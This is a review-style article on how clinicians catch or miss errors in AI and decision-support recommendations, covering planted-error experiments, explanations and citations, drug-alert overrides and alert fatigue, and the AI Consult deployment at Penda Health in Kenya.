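Before they saw the feedback, participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale. Many apparently felt some doubt and clicked "accept" anyway, though the analysis didn't test whether the people who felt doubt were the same people who accepted. This matters for sign-off because the record doesn't show any doubt a person had when they clicked "accept".

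Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case and the other half had no limit, yet they accepted almost the same number of wrong recommendations (189 and 185). The two groups also read different cases, so this result doesn't show that time doesn't matter. Another weakness is that nobody verified that the participants were clinicians, and most were nurses, who don't usually sign off on a diagnosis. Participants could also only accept or reject a recommendation, whereas in earlier research cited by Choudhury and colleagues, intensive care clinicians often accepted parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others, or waited.

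Surgeons did no better in an experiment by Morais, Godbole and colleagues in *Surgical Endoscopy*, summarised in *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an item in the surgical newsletter STITCHES. Nineteen surgeons viewed 20 still images from robotic gallbladder operations, with an overlay, supposedly from an AI, that suggested where to cut. They accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (61%) and 77% of the right ones.

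The surgeons' overall accuracy was 65.4%. These figures imply that they saw about 160 right overlays, in which case accepting every overlay would have scored about 69%, slightly better than the surgeons did. In Choudhury's study, by contrast, accepting everything would have scored 48%, and participants scored 66%. The nurses and doctors in that study weren't necessarily better reviewers than the surgeons. Their AI was wrong more than half the time, so they had many more errors to catch.

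Real surgical AI can still help on average. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose where to cut during stomach surgery, with and without AI that identified the anatomy. With the AI, their odds of choosing an unsafe line were about a quarter as high (odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.41). This is compatible with the gallbladder result, because surgeons can benefit from a tool that is usually right and still be bad at spotting its mistakes.

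The best evidence that doctors can resist bad treatment advice comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. They first compared an AI system's recommendations with the care 6,928 patients had received, and found that the AI's choices were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then asked 228 US critical care doctors to make six complex decisions with the AI's imperfect advice.

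Doctors who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen it in 31.8%. Doctors who received less prescriptive advice, which left them more room to reason for themselves, did worse, choosing the best treatment in 42.9% of decisions.

It is easy to do better than bad advice, and doctors with no AI might have done so too. Still, unlike those in the Lyndsay syndrome experiments, these doctors were specialists who already knew how to treat the condition, so they could compare the advice with what they knew.

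### Experiments on diagnosis

There are more experiments on diagnosis than on treatment. The best known is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez. Twenty-seven radiologists scored 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested score that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

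Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same images without AI. They seem to have taken the missing flag as reassurance. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

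Language models raise the same problem in a different form, because their answers come with supporting arguments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

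*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of them. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The altered suggestion was ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves, and it cited a muscle test the doctors had never been given.

Doctors with accurate suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the damage was confined to the three altered cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. All of them had taken the course, so the trial shows that training didn't make doctors immune, but not whether it helped. (Qazi's team tested a nudge to reduce the effect in a later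 trial.)

The 14-point difference is hard to interpret because nobody in the trial worked without AI. The difference combines any harm from bad advice in one group with any help from good advice in the other. The doctors given flawed suggestions might have done worse than they would have alone, or about as well.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how much this baseline can matter. Doctors saw simulated patients, with an AI's diagnosis either shown on the screen or hidden. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see its answer and in 19 of 47 (40%) where they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). Most of what looks like over-reliance in the 57% figure came from cases that were hard for both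 the doctors and the AI.

When a doctor approves a wrong AI recommendation, the AI may have misled them, or they might have made the same mistake alone. The sign-off fails to catch the error in both cases, and the result for the patient is the same. But the two cases need different remedies, because warning doctors not to trust the AI can't fix mistakes they would make without it.

Bihorac describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked unaided.

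### Would any wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to Qazi's interpretation of the trial. They argue that any wrong information would lower doctors' scores, so the result doesn't show a bias towards machines in particular. A flawed textbook or a mistaken colleague might have lowered the scores just as much.

In 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave doctors identical wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both groups.

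A randomized study of internal medicine faculty supports the same conclusion. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a report on Bioengineer.org, says the doctors rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. The Lyndsay syndrome experiments also offer indirect support. In an earlier version, Vinas and colleagues tested ordinary internet users and did not present the labels as an AI's work, and the results were much the same.

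The objection is largely right about the cause. Doctors in these studies don't seem to defer to a recommendation *because* it comes from a machine, so "automation bias" may be a misleading name for what is mostly a tendency to accept plausible advice.

If doctors are poor at rejecting wrong advice from anyone, a hospital that relies on them to catch its AI's errors still has a problem. AI advice also differs from a colleague's in practical ways. A doctor can ask a colleague how sure he is and whether he has examined the patient. An error in a widely used model can also recur in every clinic that uses it, whereas a colleague's mistaken belief affects the patients he advises on.

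Changing the label also can't test Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based explanation. Testing it would take weeks of ordinary work with a reliable system, because complacency has little time to develop over a handful of cases in an afternoon.

### Clinicians who rely too little on AI

Some experiments have found the opposite problem, that clinicians ignore correct advice. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with those of Küper and colleagues, who tested 223 dermatologists on classifying images in 2025. The dermatologists followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, but overall they rarely followed the AI. In the terms used earlier, this is a high RSR and a low RAIR, meaning that reviewers usually avoid the AI's mistakes but benefit little from its correct advice.

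In another trial led by Ethan Goh, which Sánchez reviews, fifty doctors worked through complex diagnostic cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This suggests that doctors can miss much of the benefit of having GPT-4 available, though the trial didn't establish why. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

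However, doctors can use advice well. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), by Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 50 US doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They answered questions about diagnosis, urgency, risk and treatment, then read advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers. Their decisions improved, so the advice must have corrected more mistakes than it caused. But an overall improvement can't show how the doctors would have handled a dangerous recommendation.

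The most likely reason the dermatologists resisted wrong recommendations, when the doctors in the Lyndsay syndrome experiments didn't, is that the dermatologists could judge the images for themselves. This fits the sepsis trial and the smaller drop in accuracy among the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study. Aubreville also found that pathologists with more experience, and more confidence in their abilities, depended less on the AI.

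In the ear study, professors who initially disagreed with the AI accepted its answer 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. But when the professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases, so their greater willingness to reject it may have led them to miss some correct diagnoses.

### From planted errors to practice

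In all the experiments with planted errors, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. It was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, half of the cases given to Qazi's flawed-advice group, and 52% of Choudhury's cases. Frequent errors let researchers study enough of them without needing an impractical number of cases. If the surgical AI had been wrong 1% of the time, the 19 surgeons would have had to judge 7,100 images to encounter 71 wrong overlays.

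The studies show that competent clinicians often approve wrong recommendations, partly because of the advice itself. They also allow comparisons between groups who face the same errors, such as junior and senior radiologists. But they do not show how large the effect would be in ordinary care, a limitation Sánchez notes in the mammography studies.

It is unclear whether the experiments overstate or understate how often clinicians accept wrong recommendations in practice. Participants who see an error in every second or third case have reason to stay alert, so they may catch a larger share of errors than a doctor who sees one a month. But participants in an online study risk nothing by clicking "accept", and they can't examine the patient, open an old record or phone a colleague, as a doctor in practice might.

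Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. A written case has to contain enough information for someone to find the right answer, or the researchers couldn't score it. In the myasthenia case, a careful reader could notice the antibodies and that the muscle test didn't exist. But nothing on the doctor's screen would show that the woman in the lisinopril example had stopped taking her amlodipine. Reviewers in an experiment would miss nearly 100% of errors of that type if they had only the software's information, but might miss far fewer if they could question the patient.

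The rate of mistaken rejections probably generalizes least well beyond the experiments. Participants in Choudhury's study rejected 16% of right recommendations, and the surgeons rejected 23%. Combined with the catch rates from the same studies, these figures imply, under the sign-off formula, that review does harm unless the AI is wrong more than about 25% of the time for the first group and 37% for the second. These numbers are not reliable forecasts, because people who keep catching an AI in errors will start to doubt its good advice too, and they would presumably reject less of it if the system were usually right.

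Unlike experiments, records from daily practice reflect real patients, workloads and consequences, but usually nobody knows which of the approved recommendations were wrong.

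## Whether explanations, citations and confidence scores help clinicians check

A doctor who sees only the words "add lisinopril" has to trust the software or work out the treatment himself. If the screen also showed the basis for the recommendation, he could in theory judge whether it was sound. US regulators rely on a similar idea when they ask whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation. In most experiments, though, showing the basis has done little to help clinicians catch errors. It seems to help when checking the answer takes much less work than reaching it.

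### What appears on the screen

For the woman with high blood pressure, the software could display several things:

- *Feature weights*, a ranked list of the facts that most affected the output, such as her three readings, her age and her kidney test.
- A written reason, for example that her pressure is still above target on amlodipine.
- A cited source, such as the guideline passage on adding a second drug.
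- A confidence score, such as 91%.

Software that reads scans often adds a *heat map*, which colours the parts of the image that most affected its output.

The written reason, the citations and the confidence score could all be accurate and the recommendation would still be wrong, because the patient stopped taking amlodipine in April. The written reason is probably the most useful, since it mentions amlodipine and might prompt the doctor to ask about it.

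The displayed reason may also differ from what produced the output. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguishes models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, from opaque models that need a *post hoc* explanation. In the opaque case, a second, simpler model approximates the first one's behavior, and the approximation can be wrong. Hildt describes a study of three neural networks that classified brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease, all with accuracy above 82%. The same explanation method highlighted partly different brain regions for each network.

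Developers can also make an explanation more plausible without changing the model. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three specialists correct an insulin-dosing system's explanations until they agreed with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a cut in his insulin. The original explanation listed this rise as a reason for a lower dose, and the corrected version listed it as a reason for a higher one. He and colleagues treat the original as an error in the explanation. But the dosing model did not change, and if it was using the blood sugar that way, the correction hid a fault that a doctor would want to know about.

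### Heat maps and a biased model

The best-known trial of explanations concerns diagnosis. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the study of acute respiratory failure in which a biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and it also tested heat maps. The clinicians judged from written cases and chest X-rays whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

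The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps reduced the loss by about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

That interval includes a worthwhile benefit, so the trial doesn't prove that heat maps are useless. But it was a favorable test of them, because the maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, such as areas of low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the AI.

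In a later experiment, heat maps did little to improve specialists' accuracy (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026). Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

### Choosing doses for sepsis

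Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill the patient. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose hourly doses of both for 16 written cases each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the features that most influenced those doses.

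Seeing the AI's recommended doses shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with those of doctors who saw no advice. When the advice came with an explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice, and some doctors commented that the listed features seemed physiologically implausible. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the study can't show whether the advice moved doctors closer to it.

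*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether doctors would stop dangerous advice. The experiment put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctors chose their own doses, then saw doses presented as an AI's and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give those doses automatically. The supposed AI's doses were unsafe for two of the six patients.

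The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a second opinion. That is far more than in most of the experiments with planted errors. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, but that may do little harm if the doctor's own dose is also reasonable.

The explanations don't seem to have helped. The screen showed four of them: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important features, and the most influential training cases. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked properly. On average, their eyes settled on the AI screen 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, but nearly all the extra looks went to the recommended dose. Each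 explanation drew about 94 looks in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a study of 19 people.

The doctors also didn't look back at the patient, the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. They most likely caught the unsafe doses by comparing them with the ones they had just chosen. This was easy because the unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the catch rate.

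### Explanations that persuade

More recent studies suggest that clinicians do respond to explanations, including bad ones. In a study by He and colleagues, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

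For ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with scrambled ones that made no medical sense, but kept the recommended dose the same. The benefit of the AI's help shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This is worrying, but the evidence is only suggestive because the study had eight participants and its benefit score combines accuracy with confidence.

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis.

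Spitzer and colleagues' figures give limited support for their conclusion that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists notice its mistakes. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30% of the time, while those who saw only its diagnosis followed it between 25% and 31% of the time. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), and radiologists who saw the reasoning were somewhat more willing to accept its correct answers. An advantage remained after statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, so the reasoning probably helped, but mostly by persuading radiologists to take good advice. They accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was flawed (94%) as when it was sound (91%).

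A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did worse. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. There were just 20 cases, so each comparison is based on only a few wrong diagnoses.

Persuading clinicians has some value, because they can also ignore good advice. Hildt describes an AI in Copenhagen that recognised cardiac arrests in emergency calls faster than human dispatchers and missed fewer. In a randomized trial, its alerts did not significantly increase how many arrests dispatchers identified. The system gave no reasons for its alerts, and Hildt thinks this may be partly why dispatchers disregarded them. Nobody has tested that, and the system's frequent false alarms are another plausible explanation.

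A tool that makes clinicians accept more advice will raise their average accuracy if the advice is usually right. This may explain why the literature as a whole looks more favourable than the studies of wrong advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported extra mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven reported both.

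### Citations and the CORA study

Citations look more promising than heat maps because a doctor can read the source and check whether it supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with a system called CORA. One language model plans a search of dermatology guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the passages it finds are sufficient, and searches again if they aren't, for up to three rounds. Another model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used.

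Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and marked whether each passage supported that answer. They could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

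Overall, physicians adopted CORA's right answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had first been wrong (RAIR), and kept their own right answer in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong (RSR). Both figures varied substantially with the perceived quality of the citations.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
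| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, then, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Without that apparent support they did so in only two of 25. (In the other six overturned cases, CORA had agreed with the physician's original answer.)

The physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them thought the citations supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. But these percentages imply that about 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers seemed supported. A physician who accepted every answer that seemed supported and rejected the rest would have caught only about half of the errors.

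A cited passage can make a wrong answer look well supported if it discusses the right disease and drug but lacks the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues warn that such a citation may be more dangerous than none. They also cite an experiment in which non-experts trusted a language model's answers more when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

The CORA study can't show that the citations caused physicians to abandon right answers. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomize which answers seemed supported, and no group saw CORA's answers without citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have already accepted it and read the passages generously. The most alarming figure, the share of right answers kept, is based on 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The study also used multiple-choice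 questions, so physicians couldn't examine a patient or question a medication list. A better test, which Chanda and colleagues recommend, would attach good, irrelevant and contradictory citations at random to right and wrong answers.

### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an account that fits many of these results. People weigh up, perhaps without realising it, whether to accept an AI's answer, check it, or do the task themselves. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. If reading and testing the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

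In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, participants accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where finding a route takes much longer than checking one, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given an explanation. Explanations helped more when they were easier to understand, and participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

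A simplified version of the account compares three quantities. Let *v* be the cost of checking a recommendation, *a* the cost of working out the answer alone, and *h* the cost to the reviewer of approving an error. If the AI is wrong with probability *e*, and a check always finds the error, a check is worth making when

*v* < *a* and *v* < *eh*

Suppose a check takes two minutes, and a doctor would give up 100 minutes of her time to avoid approving an error. She has reason to check only if the AI is wrong more than 2% of the time. As the AI improves, even quick checks stop seeming worthwhile. The same prediction follows from Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based explanation. The 100 minutes (*h*) reflects only how much an error matters to the doctor, and the harm to the patient may be far greater.

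*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the related claim that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify an answer. Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies and asked whether people with an AI and its explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. Explanations clearly produced this result in five, including mazes and trivia questions, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. In another three, people with the AI and its explanations did better than both, but they also did so without the explanations. The remaining 21, one of which concerned sepsis treatment, showed no such gain. The pattern fits their claim, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and none of the five successes involved treating a patient.

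### An easy check and a hard one

Suppose a man with a chest infection takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. A language model recommends the antibiotic doxycycline and advises against clarithromycin, which can raise simvastatin to dangerous levels in the blood. It cites simvastatin's official prescribing information. In about a minute, the doctor can open the document, find the sentence that rules out the combination, and ask the man whether he still takes simvastatin. Without the model, she would have had to think of the interaction herself, and doctors can miss it.

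She would need longer to check a claim that his medicines *don't* interact with the new drug. If he takes eight medicines, she has eight pairs to look up, and one citation can't cover them all. Citations also help little when the error is in the patient's record. The guideline on adding lisinopril would be easy to find and might match the software's claim exactly, but it applies to patients who are taking their amlodipine.

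Suppose a man in intensive care has sepsis, and his blood pressure is 82/45 after two litres of fluid. His doctor would start the vasopressor noradrenaline at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but the hospital's software recommends 0.25. The software resembles the AI Clinician, which was trained to recommend doses using the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. The AI Clinician supplied the advice in the 2023 study by Nagendran and colleagues. The screen lists the man's blood pressure, lactate and urine output as the most important features.

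The doctor already knew that all three matter, and she can't tell from the list why 0.25 is better than 0.1. She can't look up the right dose for this patient. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) notes that some sepsis treatments lead to lower mortality than others, but that clinicians can't necessarily tell which is better when they have to decide. She can't find out by waiting either, because she will never know how the patient would have done on the other dose.

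She can only really check the dose by choosing one herself and comparing the two, which takes as much work as deciding alone. The comparison will expose a wildly unsafe dose, as it seems to have done in the simulated ward. But she can't use it to judge whether a moderately unusual dose is a mistake or an improvement, and a system that always matched her judgement would be of little use. For decisions like this, a trial of the software in many patients would give her much better grounds for trusting or rejecting it than anything it could display beside a single dose.

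A doctor could use confidence scores to decide which answers most need checking, and some researchers have tried colour-coded signals for this purpose. A score doesn't make any individual answer easier to check. The scores have to be *calibrated*, meaning that about nine in ten of the recommendations marked 90% are right. Even a well-calibrated score can mislead in a particular case, because it reflects only the information the software has.

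Research cited by Chanda and colleagues suggests that language models are poor at detecting when their own medical answers are unreliable. If a model scores its errors as highly as its correct answers, a doctor who checks only the low-scoring answers will miss many of the errors.

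## Review in daily practice: overrides, workload and patient outcomes

Clinicians in ordinary clinics and hospitals approve some bad advice and reject a lot of good advice. To measure how often each happens, researchers usually need a panel of doctors to reread the notes.

### Drug alerts

Much of the field evidence concerns drug alerts. Clinicians *override* (reject or dismiss) most warnings about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

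Override rates were already high in older research. HealthExec's *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients* describes a three-year study at a large teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. According to the article, 60% of the overrides were appropriate, despite the headline. That share varied widely by type of alert and was only 2.2% for kidney-related alerts.

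O'Sullivan and colleagues found an even wider spread, with the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranging from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. An average of such figures would mean little, so a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors are ignoring good warnings has to check each type of alert in its own system.

Some overrides are the start of a proper check. In the kidney disease trial by Samal and colleagues, described earlier, doctors overrode the blood pressure alert 59.6% of the 1,243 times it fired. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement (22.7% of all firings), review the chart (15.1%) or talk to the patient (14.4%). Some added that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug. In the lisinopril example, overriding the alert to talk to the patient would be the best response, because the doctor would learn about the amlodipine.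 But picking a reason from a list is also the quickest way to close the alert, and the recorded reason doesn't show whether the conversation took place.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests that clinicians override alerts selectively. It covers warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 60% for patients with a history of taking such drugs and, based on the published counts, about 4% for everyone else. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had been fine on the drug before would be fine again, which is a legitimate reason to override but not always a safe one.

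The alerts are popular with hospitals, but it is less clear that they help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight adequate studies, with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27) but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 0.56 to 1.34). *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, which reviewed decision support more broadly, was more positive, finding moderately strong evidence that computerized ordering with drug-related decision support reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it prevents harm to patients.

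### How alert fatigue develops

*Alert fatigue* is declining attention to alerts after seeing many that did not matter. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes. One is overload, in which a clinician is too busy to sort useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitization, in which a clinician sees the same alert so often that they stop responding to it.

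False alarms increase both overrides and workload. Suppose a patient's record lists an allergy to a drug that she has since taken several times without trouble. The alert fires every time the drug is prescribed, and the doctor is right to dismiss it each time, but dismissing it becomes automatic. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that such habits lead clinicians to miss true alerts.

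Alerts can also come at the wrong time. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else. One thought the alerts in use were too poor to cause fatigue, since nobody relied on them.

A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, though studies often treat it as proof, because clinicians may have ignored the alert from its first day rather than grown tired of it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how to tell whether fatigue was present. It recommends looking for a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline.

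How a hospital should respond depends on why clinicians dismiss alerts. If they dismiss all types at the same high rate, they are probably tired of alerts, and fewer, more specific ones should help. If they wrongly dismiss one dangerous type more often than the others, they may be misjudging the danger. The hospital would then do better to make that alert's severity clearer than to cut alerts, which could remove needed warnings.

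Hospitals also find it hard to remove bad alerts. Staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said their organisation counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed and showed accurate information, regardless of whether clinicians accepted it or patients benefited. The organisation was reluctant to add new alerts but rarely retired old ones.

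### AI Consult in Kenya

The most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to a language model in real care comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and can diagnose and prescribe independently. In 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, to its record system. The tool reverses the usual order of review. The officer first writes a diagnosis and plan, then the AI comments on them, and the officer decides whether to change anything.

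In the first version, officers had to press a button to get the comments. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of consultations over eight months. It also reports that a tool of this kind depends on clinicians realising they need help, so an overconfident officer won't press the button.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs by itself whenever the officer finishes a section of the record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe its three signals:

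- A green tick means that the AI has no concerns.
- A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the officer can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a safety-critical problem. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can then leave the plan as it is.

Penda first tried running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Some officers also wrote their notes late, so a patient might already have gone to collect the medicine when the warning appeared. Penda had to coach them to write notes as they went along.

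### Harmful advice that reached the notes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which an officer had used the first version. The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%) and classed 37 of these as major concerns. The most common fault was an unsuitable drug. (Outright inventions were rarer, though in one case the model took "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.)

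Officers seemed to adopt 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations in the final notes, 25 fully and 42 partly. Penda followed up and found no patients harmed as a result.

The tool also caught officers' own mistakes. In 118 consultations, it removed a risk already in the officer's notes, fully in 67 and partly in 51. (The paper's abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118, unlike the detailed results.) In another 362, the officer kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the tool. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice.

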